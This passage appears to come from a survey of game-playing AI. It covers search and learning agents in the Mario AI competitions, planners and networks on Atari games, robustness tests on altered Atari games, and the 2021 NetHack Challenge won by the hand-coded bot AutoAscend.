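A* navigation alone scored higher than the best evolved trees without it, but a hybrid of A* and evolved trees scored far higher than either. These average scores do not show how often the hybrid finished a level.

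### What still went wrong

Dead ends and long jumps were still causing failures at the end of 2010. None of the agents cleared every level at CIG.

The behaviour-tree team's own entry, which came fourth at CIG, had two hand-written routines for dead ends. One detected a trap ahead and moved Mario backwards until there was nothing above his head. The other looked for a platform he could jump onto to take the upper route. These routines need no long search, but they work only for the kind of trap they were designed for.

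The team's later hybrid handled the problem more generally. It stored the fixed blocks that Mario passed and mapped the places where he could stand, with links for walking, jumping and falling, so it could plan a way back through parts of the level that were no longer on screen. The search was also much smaller because its nodes were places on the map instead of complete game states, much as in the last column of the passage example. But the map left out Mario's speed and the moving enemies, so the agent needed its evolved reactions to survive the route A* chose.

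Long jumps cause a different problem because a planner cannot distinguish a safe jump from a fatal one until its simulation reaches the landing. If time runs out while Mario is still above the gap, both can look like excellent progress to the right.

Schäfer's tests suggest that these weaknesses remained in 2025, even on a modern desktop processor. He used levels like those of 2009 and 50 others that were closer to the original Super Mario Bros. and averaged 3,081 units long. On those 50, his rebuilt A* agent reached an average of 2,528 units, and 2,689 after he stopped it from choosing plans that ended above a gap. The Monte Carlo planner with the same protection reached 2,686. Schäfer concluded that both agents still struggled with obstacles that required them to change their plan.

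### The learning track

Agents that learned while playing did badly in 2009, when they played each level only once. The learning track was meant to give them a fairer chance. An agent played the same level 10,000 times, and the organisers scored only its 10,001st attempt. The track had four entrants in 2010, and the winner was a version of REALM that kept evolving its rules during the practice runs. It scored 45,017, against 19,054 for the unchanged A* agent.

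The difference is large, but it measures how well an agent can specialise in a level it has already played. The A* agent could not use the practice runs, so it played its last attempt much like its first. REALM could try thousands of variations and keep what worked. In a game without randomness, even a memorised list of button presses can do well.

An agent can also learn things from practice that no planner can work out in advance. Togelius and colleagues point out that an agent can in principle clear an unfamiliar level, but usually has to know the level to finish in the shortest time with the highest score. One reason, according to Claessens's account of the 2012 rules, is that agents received points for coins and hidden blocks, but the interface did not show where the hidden rewards were. An agent could discover them in one attempt and collect them in the next.

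Skill of this kind may not carry over to other levels. When Nicolau and colleagues trained behaviour trees without A* on a single set of ten levels, the trees scored close to 40,000 on that set but averaged 21,668 on unseen sets, slightly less than the fixed routine that ran right and jumped. With A* navigation, trees trained on one set averaged 34,224 on unseen levels, but this average fell with further training. Replacing one of five training sets in every generation produced the best results on new levels, with or without A*. The learning track did not test agents on new levels, so its results cannot show whether what REALM learned would help it on other levels.

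### Why the gameplay track lapsed

In 2011 and 2012 the gameplay track attracted fewer than the five entries the organisers required for an official result. The learning track also had too few. Togelius and colleagues found this puzzling, because researchers were still publishing papers based on the software and dozens of university courses used it for assignments. Most of the agents from this research never entered the competition.

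The organisers mainly blamed themselves for the low turnout. They had not provided a reliable system for submitting agents or a central public record of the results, and entrants struggled to find out which version of the software to use. They contrasted this with the Ms. Pac-Man competition, where a website tested entries automatically and kept a current league table. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no direct evidence of why people stayed away. The harder levels of 2010 may also have discouraged some entrants, as Baumgarten's video had the year before.

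In 2013 the organisers still described REALM as the state of the art for efficient Mario playing. The competition had no official results after 2010, so no later agent had had a chance to beat REALM there. The organisers relaunched the contest in 2013 as the Platformer AI Competition, with graphics from the open-source game SuperTux. It began with only two tracks, one for agents that play like humans and one for programs that generate levels.

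## Planners and neural networks on Atari games

In the Mario contests, the agents that searched were also the ones with a simulator, so nobody could tell how much search and the simulator each contributed. Atari games allowed a cleaner comparison. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) added an interface for AI programs to an existing emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An agent can use it to play dozens of games with the same 18 joystick actions, and the software reads each game's score as the reward.

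The interface can also save the exact state of a game and restore it later, so planners can use the emulator as a perfect forward model. The researchers published baseline scores on 55 games for planners and for learning agents, which had no access to the model. They scored each learning agent after it had practised a game 5,000 times. These early learners estimated the value of an action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as which colors appear in which part of the screen, rather than with a neural network.

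| Game | Best learning agent | Breadth-first search | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 2,136 | 290,700 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 288 | 5,132 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 1,324 | 12,860 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 0 | 22,610 |

In 49 of the 55 games, at least one of the two searches beat every learning agent and every simple baseline, such as pressing random buttons. But breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on, lost to the learners in three of these four games, even though it used the same perfect emulator as its forward model. With 18 actions and 60 frames per second, there are about $10^{75}$ ways to play a single second, and the search reached only about a third of a second ahead. In Seaquest, a submarine has to pick up divers and surface before its air runs out, which takes much longer than that.

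The planners also read the console's memory, which human players can't see, but this probably explains little of their lead. One of the learning agents received all 1,024 bits of that memory and did slightly worse overall than the best agent that used only the screen.

The planners were too slow to play in real time. They took about 15 seconds per action in games that call for 12 actions per second, so five minutes of play would take about 15 hours.

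### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which Schäfer compared with A* in Mario, needs no heuristic and no described goal, only a simulator and a reward. The version that Bellemare and colleagues used is called UCT, and it repeats four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of positions already explored, taking the action with the highest priority at each one.
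2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and play random actions from there for a fixed number of steps.
3. Add up the rewards and update the average of every action along the path.
4. Restore the saved position and start again.

When the budget runs out, the agent plays the action with the best average. The priority in step 1 is

$$\bar{R}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{R}_a$ is the average reward after action $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It tried jumping 80 times with an average of 0.6 and waiting 20 times with an average of 0.4. Jumping has a priority of 0.84 and waiting 0.88, so the search tries waiting next, even though it looks worse, because 20 tries are weaker evidence than 80.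 If the average for waiting stays at 0.4, the search goes back to jumping after four more tries. Most of the simulations therefore go to promising actions, and the search can look much further ahead along them than breadth-first search can.

### Training a network to copy a planner

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network to play Atari games from the screen alone. The network received the last four frames as input. The training algorithm stored past experiences and trained the network on them repeatedly.

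The network was fast but scored well below the planners. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues tried to combine a planner's skill with a network's speed. They had a UCT planner play each of seven games 800 times, which took a few days per game, and trained a network to predict the planner's choice from the last four frames. The trained network used no simulator at test time and chose an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the planner took seconds.

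When a network is trained to copy a planner, a known problem is that its small mistakes lead to positions the planner never reached, for which the network has no examples. The study's best agent addressed this by alternating between collecting examples and training. After the planner had played the first 200 games, the partly trained network chose the moves, and the planner only recorded what it would have done in each position. The network then trained on those positions too.

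| Game | Deep Q-network | Network trained on the planner | Planner | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 | 20% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 | 64% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 | 5% |

The network trained on the planner beat the deep Q-network in six of the seven games. In Pong, both were close to the maximum. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference must lie in their training, probably in the planner's advice. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Guo and colleagues took the deep Q-network's scores from the 2013 paper, and that network had received a different amount and kind of training. Still, the result suggests that a forward model can be useful during training even if the finished agent doesn't use it. The benefit varies a lot between games, and in Space Invaders most of the planner's advantage disappeared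 without the simulator.

The network also learned the planner's weaknesses. In Seaquest, rescuing divers earns points only when the submarine surfaces with six of them, which takes longer than the planner could look ahead. The planner therefore never went out of its way to collect divers, and neither did the network.

All the scores in the table come from agents that pressed a random button 5% of the time, as the deep Q-network did in its own tests. Without the random presses, the Breakout score of the network trained on the planner rose from 215 to 380, but its Space Invaders score rose only from 670 to 692. An occasional wrong action evidently lowers the score more in games where it is harder to recover from.

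### Iterated Width and the novelty rule

UCT has trouble when random play almost never finds a reward. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic to earn a point, which takes at least 240 upward moves. Six of the 18 joystick actions move it up, six move it down and six do nothing, so random play rarely gets it far, and UCT scored no points.

Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, replaced random play with a search for novel states. Their planner, Iterated Width, is a breadth-first search that discards most of the states it generates. The console's memory has 128 bytes, each with 256 possible values. In its simplest form, the search keeps a new state only if at least one byte has a value that byte has not had earlier in the search.

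Suppose the memory held only the chicken's row and the position of one car, with ten possible values each. There are 100 combinations, but the search keeps at most 19 of them, because each one after the starting state must add a new row or a new car position. The search keeps the first state it reaches with the chicken in row 5, and keeps later ones only if the car is in a position that hasn't appeared before. Because it keeps any state with a new row, the search moves the chicken up the road without any information that crossing earns points. But it may discard a combination that matters, such as the chicken being in row 5 exactly when the car is out of the way.

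In the real games, the rule limits the search to 589,824 states per decision, a large but feasible number. A less strict rule, which also keeps new pairs of values, would allow more than 19 billion. The strict version typically searched at least six seconds ahead.

With the same limit on simulated frames, Iterated Width beat UCT in 31 of 54 games, including Freeway, and lost in 19. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time, so the researchers' description of Iterated Width as performing "at the level of UCT" is fair. Iterated Width also outscored the 2013 deep Q-network in all seven games for which that network had results.

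These planners still relied on the console's memory and the emulator. In *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018) applied the novelty rule to the screen instead of the memory. They reported scores that compared well with those of people and learning methods, in almost real time and without training. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) replaced the emulator with a model that the program had learned, so the planner no longer needed a simulator from the organisers, but it did need training.

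### When the games became easier

The scores from 2012 to 2015 are out of date. By 2020, learned agents had passed the human reference scores in all the Atari games, according to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They doubt that these scores mean what people take them to mean. Researchers usually train and test an Atari agent on the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had already raised concerns that research groups were testing their agents in different ways, and Blüml and colleagues followed their recommendations. These included sticky actions, which gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action. Sticky actions guard against memorised button presses but leave the game itself the same.

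Blüml and colleagues studied how agents perform when a game is changed to make it easier, because failure on an easier version cannot be blamed on added difficulty. They used HackAtari, a set of altered games first described in *HackAtari* (2024). The set had more than 200 variations by 2025. The games' source code is not public, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory during play, for example to hold an enemy still or change the color of a paddle.

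The researchers tested agents on 17 games, with one to four altered versions of each. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original game, and none had seen the altered versions. The researchers also recruited people online and included 128 of them in the analysis. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

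| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, without enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite, with the ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout, with a red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong, with an opponent that freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |

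IMPALA is a reinforcement learning method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Its agents here used a more complex network than the deep Q-network. Of the methods that learn from pixels, it held up best when the games were altered, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People did better on the altered version in 13 of those games.

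The most striking case is Kangaroo, in which the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. With the monkeys removed, the networks scored almost nothing, even though the level could no longer hurt the player. An agent that used to punch monkeys would inevitably lose some points, but the fruit and the joey were still there, and people who had played for under an hour scored 2,431.

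The comparison with people is uneven. People played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the 15 minutes they spent on it, while the networks' policies were fixed. People also knew from experience outside the game that a red ball is still a ball. The results therefore leave open whether a network could learn the altered games, perhaps quickly, but they show that a high score in the original game is a very poor guide to how a fixed policy will behave after a small change. Baumgarten had predicted in 2009 that learning algorithms would cope better than his planner if someone changed Mario's rules. That may still be true of an agent that keeps learning, but it is not true of most of these fixed networks.

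The tests also left out some of the strongest methods, including the first agent to pass the human reference score in every game and all agents that plan with a learned model.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to score 21 points wins. The computer's paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. Its height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, so an agent can return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

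Blüml and colleagues credit the discovery of this shortcut to work published in 2024 by Quentin Delfosse and others. The shortcut is hard to spot in an ordinary network. One common tool highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decisions, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. In Pong, it highlights the ball and both paddles, which a good player might well watch too.

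Delfosse's group built agents called SCoBots, which convert the screen into a list of named objects with their positions and then choose actions from relations between those objects. Their policies can take the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The symbolic agents had learned the same shortcut as the neural ones, relying on the height of the opponent's paddle when they should have relied on the ball. Naming the objects did not prevent this, but a person can find the shortcut by reading the tree.

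The altered game confirmed that the PPO agent was relying on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. HackAtari freezes that paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, so its position no longer indicates where the ball is. The ball is as visible as before, and the opponent is no harder to beat. The PPO agent went from winning by about 18 points to losing by about 15, roughly the margin by which the human beginners lost the original game. IMPALA's score barely changed, so a network that learns from pixels need not learn this shortcut.

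Training did not discourage the shortcut, because the opponent always followed the ball and watching the paddle earned as much reward as watching the ball. Training favors the ball only if it includes games in which the opponent doesn't follow it, or if the designers restrict what the agent can see. A PPO agent whose input kept the objects and masked out the background dropped only from 18 to 12 in the altered Pong, even though it had trained on a fifth as many frames. In Breakout with the red paddle and ball, the score fell from 216 to 99 with the same kind of input, and from 391 to 4 without it. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. However, the agents that worked with objects usually lost a large part of their score too when the change affected how a game plays and not just how it looks. For example, the masked agent scored zero in Kangaroo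 without the monkeys.

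## The 2021 NetHack Challenge

Facebook AI Research, three universities and the competition platform AIcrowd organised the NetHack Challenge in 2021 for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) promised "a showdown between neural and symbolic methods". Each game started differently, whereas an Atari game starts in much the same way every time. Unlike the planners in the Atari studies, the agents could not save a game and return to it.

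### The game and its learning environment

In NetHack, the hero has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon about 50 levels deep, escape with it, and get through five very difficult final levels to offer it to a god. The hero starts in one of 13 roles, and some, such as the Valkyrie, are much easier to play than others, such as the Tourist.

Much of what a player needs to know is hidden. The screen shows one level at a time, and the player has to work out what an unfamiliar potion or wand does. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues) gives the example of Medusa's island, which lies across a stretch of water. The water can rust armour and erase scrolls, a kraken can drown the hero, and Medusa's gaze kills at once. A can of grease protects against rust, wet scrolls and the kraken, unless the can is cursed, in which case the hero drops his weapon.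 A towel over the eyes or a mirror counters Medusa's gaze. A player who doesn't know these tricks will probably learn about each danger by dying, and then have to start again in a new dungeon.

Küttler and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment in 2020. It lets a program play the unmodified game, version 3.6.6, through an interface like those used for Atari games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 21 by 79 symbols, the game's latest message, the hero's inventory and statistics such as health and hunger. The symbols identify monsters and objects by type, so a neural network does not have to learn to recognize a jackal from pixels.

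The environment also came with seven smaller tasks, such as finding a staircase or collecting gold. On the task of earning a high score, neural networks trained for a billion steps averaged 748 points as a Monk, 573 as a Valkyrie, 314 as a Wizard and 11 as a Tourist. Küttler and colleagues proposed calling the game solved once agents could win ten games in a row with random roles in unseen dungeons. This would be a modest standard of reliability, since ten straight wins are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

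### The rules of the challenge

The organisers gave agents 113 actions, in effect the whole keyboard, compared with 23 in the earlier score task. They also varied the hero's role, race, alignment and gender from game to game, so that a program that could only play a Valkyrie would do badly.

Entrants could build and train their agents in any way they liked, on their own hardware, but during the test an agent could not reset the game or return to an earlier position. This ruled out searching in the real game, and Facebook AI concluded that it made Monte Carlo tree search impossible. However, NetHack's source code is public, like that of Infinite Mario Bros., so an entrant could have built a separate simulator, as Baumgarten did. NetHack's hidden rooms and chance events would have made such a simulator far less reliable than his.

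In the first phase, from June to October, AIcrowd ran each submission on 512 games within two hours. The best 15 entries in each track qualified for the final phase, in which a team could have three submissions tested, each on 4,096 games over about a day. If a submission's games had run one after another, each game would have had about 21 seconds.

The organisers ranked submissions by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. They offered prizes for the best overall agent, the best academic or independent team, the best neural agent and the best symbolic agent, according to the competition's website, NetHack Challenge (2021). The challenge drew 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions. Seventeen entrants reached the final phase.

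### AutoAscend

The winner, AutoAscend, contains no neural network. Hambro and colleagues, who include organisers and entrants, describe it as two large pieces of hand-written code, one that keeps track of the game and one that chooses actions.

The first piece makes up for how little the screen shows. AutoAscend records the layout of every level it has visited, where each staircase leads, what lies on the floor and how old each corpse is, because old corpses are dangerous to eat. It also identifies unknown objects by combining clues, such as the price a shopkeeper asks. It can sometimes use elimination, because each appearance belongs to exactly one kind of object. If three potion colours and three kinds of potion are still unmatched, identifying two of the colours settles the third.

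The second piece is a set of *strategies*, routines for goals such as exploring a level, fighting or eating. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) counts eleven at the top level. According to the notes to the published code, AutoAscend, each strategy has a starting condition and a behaviour, and one strategy can interrupt another. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over. If the hero's health then falls too low, emergency healing interrupts the fight. Exploration continues when neither fighting nor healing applies.

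The strategies work with whole actions instead of keystrokes, and a wrapper around the keyboard presses the right sequence of keys and handles any pop-up messages. Throwing a dagger, for example, takes three keys: one to start the throw, one to pick the dagger from the inventory and one for the direction. The meaning of a key depends on what came before it, so one misplaced keystroke can turn a throw into a different action.

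#### One decision in a fight

In a fight, AutoAscend chooses among 34 actions. It can move, strike, use a ranged weapon or zap a wand in any of eight directions, which makes 32. It can also wait, or write the word "Elbereth" on the floor, which makes most monsters flee. A hand-written formula scores every action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. It chooses its weapon separately, always taking the best one available.

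Suppose the hero has a sword and some daggers but no wand. A jackal is next to him to the north and a floating eye next to him to the east. His dog is two squares to the west, with a hostile gnome just behind it. Without a wand, he can't use any of the eight zaps. He has targets to strike in two directions and to throw at in three, and monsters block two of the eight squares around him. That leaves 13 actions: six steps, two strikes, three throws, writing and waiting. The scores below are illustrative, not AutoAscend's own.

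| Action | What counts for or against it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the jackal | It is attacking, and a blow will probably kill it | 20 |
| Throw a dagger at the jackal | Similar damage, but he must pick the dagger up again | 14 |
| Throw a dagger at the floating eye | Safe, but the jackal keeps biting | 5 |
| Write "Elbereth" | The jackal may flee, but nothing dies | 3 |
| Step away (six directions) | The jackal can follow | 1 or less |
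| Wait | The jackal gets a free bite | 0 |
| Throw a dagger at the gnome | The dog is in the way | −50 |
| Strike the floating eye | The hero may be paralysed | −100 |

AutoAscend would strike the jackal and then score all 34 actions again on the next turn. With the jackal dead, throwing a dagger at the floating eye would score highest.

The large penalty in the last row encodes knowledge that the program's developers had before they started. NetHackWiki's *Standard strategy* warns that a hero who fights a floating eye hand to hand can be paralysed for hundreds of turns, defenceless against any passing monster. A learning agent would have to discover this from experience, and the harm may come long after the blow that caused it.

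The procedure looks only one action ahead, so AutoAscend isn't a planner in the way the Mario agents are. A small exception is its use of certain wands whose rays bounce off walls and can hit the hero. Before zapping one, AutoAscend simulates the ray's possible paths and their probabilities. The AutoAscend team thought the scoring formula could be improved a lot and suggested training a network to choose among the 34 actions.

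#### Three rules for eating

The team found that managing food made a big difference, especially for roles that are bad at fighting. AutoAscend follows three rules:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until the hero is full.
2. If there are none, eat rations from the inventory once the hero is hungry.
3. As a last resort, pray when the hero starts fainting from hunger, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

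A successful prayer cures hunger, but praying too often angers the god. AutoAscend waits 500 turns between prayers, half as long as NetHackWiki recommends. It also waits until the hero is fainting from hunger, whereas NetHackWiki recommends praying one stage earlier, when the hero is weak.

### RAPH

RAPH, the hybrid that won the neural track, uses a neural network trained for combat to choose its action when the nearest monster is within a set range. Otherwise, it goes through a list of hand-written skills and uses the first one that applies.

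The network chooses among 19 actions: moving or striking in eight directions, using a ranged weapon in eight, waiting, praying, and writing "Elbereth". Its hand-made input describes the hero's condition, the map and the monsters. After training, it moved or struck in 66% of its steps, used ranged weapons in 21.6% and waited in 11%. It hardly ever prayed or wrote "Elbereth".

The team trained the network with reinforcement learning on an edited version of the game. They kept only the stretches with a hostile monster in view and joined them together, leaving out the steps that other skills controlled. If the hero fights for 10 steps, walks for 300 and fights again, the second fight directly follows the first. This makes it much easier to tell which actions earned the reward, because hundreds of steps of walking no longer separate the fights. However, the network cannot learn when to seek or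 avoid a fight, since the written code makes those decisions.

### The agents that relied on training

The organisers supplied a baseline agent for the neural track, trained with IMPALA for up to half a billion steps. During the competition, the team Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 published a second baseline, based on a form of PPO. After less than a day of training on a single graphics card, it reached a mean score of about 700, compared with 400 for the first. It converted the game's symbols into a colour image, which sped up training but lost some details, including each monster's exact type. It also spent much of its training stuck in menus and never learned to play Tourists, Healers or Wizards well.

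Most submissions built on one of these two baselines. The symbolic teams had no baseline and often wrote many thousands of lines of code from scratch.

KakaoBrain, which came second in the neural track, trained its whole policy from scratch by reinforcement learning, without hand-written skills like RAPH's. Its developers still gave it a lot of help. They split each decision into parts, first the type of action and then the direction, item or spell it needed, and offered the network only choices valid at that moment. They parsed the screen to list spells and the items the hero could pick up. They also trained separate networks for five of the harder roles, each with its own extra reward. Healers earned reward for gaining health, Tourists for killing monsters by throwing things and Wizards for killing them with spells.

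Each policy trained for 10 billion steps on a cluster with 16 graphics cards. At the reported speed of 100,000 frames per second, that takes about 28 hours.

Which agent counts as the best purely trained one depends on how much of this help is acceptable. Hambro and colleagues present KakaoBrain as the leading neural entry after the hybrid RAPH. Piterbarg and colleagues exclude KakaoBrain because of its hand-designed actions and role-specific training, and name the third-place Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 as the best instead.

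### The results

According to the organisers' report on the NetHack Challenge website, no agent won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, so the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic agents took the top three places, led by AutoAscend with about 5,300 points, and the top three agents in the neural track took the next three. In *The 1st place (3/4 tracks) solution source code*, michal_sypetkowski (2022) reported on behalf of the AutoAscend team that it had won three of the four tracks. This was the most any team could win, because the symbolic and neural tracks were mutually exclusive.

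AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times RAPH's, and the highest score by a symbolic agent in a single game was five times the highest by a neural agent. Piterbarg and colleagues give a ratio of more than four between the medians, probably because they compared AutoAscend with fully neural agents. Luck can't explain a difference of this size over 4,096 games. AutoAscend's result has also held up in a later collection of 109,545 of its games, where its median was 5,422.

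The neural track made progress too. Its best median was nearly five times that of the 2020 baseline.

AutoAscend played at most 12,288 games in the final phase and lost them all. This gives a 95% upper bound on its win rate of about 0.02%, or one win in roughly 4,000 games. The true rate is almost certainly far lower, because only one in 20 of its Valkyries, which were among its best characters, reached level 10 of the dungeon.

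Hand-written programs had won NetHack before, and BotHack was the first, according to NetHackWiki. But Hambro and colleagues point out that earlier programs often relied on bugs that the game's developers have since removed, and they knew of none that had won version 3.6.6.

### What the score rewarded

Against the minimum winning score of 12,200, AutoAscend's median might look like 43% of a win. The rules for points, as NetHackWiki sets them out, show why it is nothing of the kind. At the end of a game, the player gets 50 points for every level below the first and 1,000 for each level beyond the twentieth, up to 10,000. In the shallowest possible dungeon, a winner has to go down to level 45. The points for depth alone are

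$$50 \times (45 - 1) + 10{,}000 = 12{,}200$$

A player who wins with the minimum score has killed no monsters for points and has dropped his treasure before the end. AutoAscend scored mainly by killing monsters, each of which is worth four times its experience points. A game that reaches level 10 earns only 450 points for depth, so most of a score of 5,300 must come from other sources. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored over 30,000, well above the minimum for a win, without coming close to winning.

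For most entrants, the points for going deeper were therefore not worth the risk. Descending from level 1 to level 5 earns 200 points but exposes a weak hero to much more dangerous monsters. The organisers found that many agents instead "camped" near the top of the dungeon and killed whatever turned up. Hambro and colleagues saw signs that RAPH and the third-placed neural agent stayed on the first level, apart from accidents such as falling through a hole.

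Because the median score decided the ranking, teams worked on their weakest roles. Suppose an agent scored 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 12,000 and 40,000 in five games. Doubling the best score would leave the median at 5,000, but raising the second-worst from 2,000 to 6,000 would lift it to 6,000. Ending the 40,000-point game at 10,000 would also leave the median unchanged and lower only the mean, which was used to break ties. Some agents did stop once they had passed a certain score, which saved time for other games. The evidence of this is clearest for RAPH and the second-placed symbolic agent.

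The organisers had put ascensions first to prevent this kind of play. A single win in 4,096 games would have outranked any median score, so in principle a team could have ignored the score and risked everything to reach the bottom. But winning was so far out of reach that the first criterion gave nobody a reason to descend. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests record achievements along the way, and later benchmarks have used other measures of progress.

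Ranking by median score was useful because it rewarded agents that could cope with any role they were given. A ranking by mean score would have given more weight to a few very high-scoring games by Valkyries and Samurai. In the large collection of AutoAscend's games, the mean of 10,105 was almost twice the median. The problem was combining the median with a score that mostly counted kills.

### How the heroes died

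Hambro and colleagues list the most common endings for each finalist. A dash means that the ending was not among an agent's top four.

| Ending | AutoAscend | RAPH | KakaoBrain | Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 34% | 46% | 11% | – |
| Died of starvation | 5% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Killed by a jackal | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Killed by a giant bat | 3% | – | 4% | – |
| Killed by a sewer rat | – | 3% | – | 5% |
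| Poisoned by rotten food | – | – | – | 6% |

"Quit" probably covers games that an agent ended on purpose, since the two agents with the clearest signs of stopping early also have the highest shares of quit games, with 46% for RAPH and 44% for the second-placed symbolic agent. It may also include games that ended for technical reasons.

The monsters in the table are among the weakest in the game, but they are little evidence of how well the agents fought, because many of the victims were already helpless. For AutoAscend, the most common circumstance of death was having fainted from lack of food, at 32%. A hero who has fainted cannot fight back, so even a jackal can kill him. Hunger therefore contributed to many more deaths than the 5% recorded as starvation.

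Hambro and colleagues think that staying near the top of the dungeon contributed to these deaths, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. But this can't be the whole explanation, because RAPH seemed to stay on the first level and its hero fainted in only 29% of games, compared with 93% for AutoAscend's. The heroes became weak with hunger about equally often, in 94% of RAPH's games and 95% of AutoAscend's. A likely reason AutoAscend's hero fainted more often is its third eating rule, which did not allow a prayer until the hero was already fainting. AutoAscend may also have played longer games, giving it more time to run out of food.

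The fourth-placed neural agent took more risks than RAPH, which hardly left the first level. It probably explored more of the dungeon but finished behind RAPH. It starved in only 42 games, against 416 for RAPH, and its most common killers were dwarves (10%) and gnome lords (8%). Küttler and colleagues had seen a similar pattern during training in 2020. As their agents learned to go deeper, gnome lords killed more of them and fewer starved.

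Every agent's scores depended heavily on its character's role. Barbarians, Monks, Samurai and Valkyries usually had higher medians than Healers, Rogues, Tourists and Wizards, and much higher best scores. The harder roles partly explain the low overall median. An agent that played only Valkyries would have scored much higher, so scores from this contest are hard to compare with results for a single role.

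### Why the symbolic agents won

The organisers gave three main explanations. First, good play in NetHack consists of long sequences of actions with a clear purpose, such as finding the town in the Gnomish Mines. A programmer can code such a sequence and specify when to use it, whereas a network has to discover it by trial and error, from rare and delayed rewards. Second, symbolic agents remember everything they have seen, while a network tends not to retain information that earns no immediate reward. Third, a programmer can copy facts from the game's wiki into the code, but nobody had a good way to give them to a learning agent. Piterbarg and colleagues added that symbolic agents can notice and correct their own errors.

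These explanations are all plausible, but the contest could not test them separately because the agents differed in all of these respects at once. RAPH provides a partial check, since it had written strategies, a map of the dungeon and expert rules about when to use each skill, yet scored little more than a third as much as AutoAscend. Dividing the work among strategies was therefore not enough. The difference could be due to the quality of RAPH's trained fighter, AutoAscend's many extra routines, or the fact that RAPH stayed on the first level and stopped early. A much better test of learned against written combat would be to put a trained network in charge of AutoAscend's 34 combat actions, as its developers suggested, and leave everything else unchanged.

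AutoAscend contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, none of which came from the program's own experience. Its damage calculations come from the game's source code and the wiki, and its files contain tables of the game's symbols and objects. It is programmed with details such as how to turn a long sword into Excalibur by dipping it in a fountain, and how to leave a closed vault by dropping the hero's gold and following the guard out. It can solve Sokoban, a set of boulder-pushing puzzles inside the dungeon, and it checks for monsters before pushing a boulder that would block its way.

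Some of these rules may have had measurable effects. AutoAscend does not use ranged weapons when its pet is in the way, and it killed its pet in 530 games, compared with 1,441 for RAPH. One line of code can prevent this kind of mistake, but the two agents differed in too many other ways to credit the rule with the whole gap.

The neural agents also had human help. KakaoBrain encoded advice about how to play by giving Tourists an extra reward for killing by throwing things. This reward gave much less guidance than a rule would, because the network still had to learn what to throw, when, and at what. AutoAscend had an advantage partly because its developers could add a fact in an afternoon and see it work in the next game. On this reading, the contest measured how quickly people could turn what they knew about NetHack into a working agent at least as much as it compared two ways of making decisions.

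The organisers found that many of the best symbolic entrants had extensive machine learning experience, and that both of the winning symbolic teams had originally meant to enter the neural track. During the contest, which lasted less than five months, those two teams found that their symbolic methods scaled better. AutoAscend's published code still has optional support for MuZero, the program that mastered Atari games by planning with a learned model.

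That judgement applies to the learning methods of the time and to the way entrants used them. Nearly all the neural submissions were model-free agents trained by trial and error, because both baselines were. Recordings of more than five million human games were publicly available, and the organisers suggested that future contests encourage learning from such recordings. AutoAscend soon became another source of recorded play, after its developers released the code in April 2022.

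## Neural networks trained on the winning NetHack bot's games

AutoAscend differed from the neural networks it beat in so many ways that the results of the NetHack Challenge could not show why AutoAscend scored higher. Piterbarg and colleagues investigated this experimentally by training networks to copy AutoAscend's play from recordings of its games. These networks did not have to discover good play through rare rewards, so the researchers could give them some of AutoAscend's other advantages one at a time.

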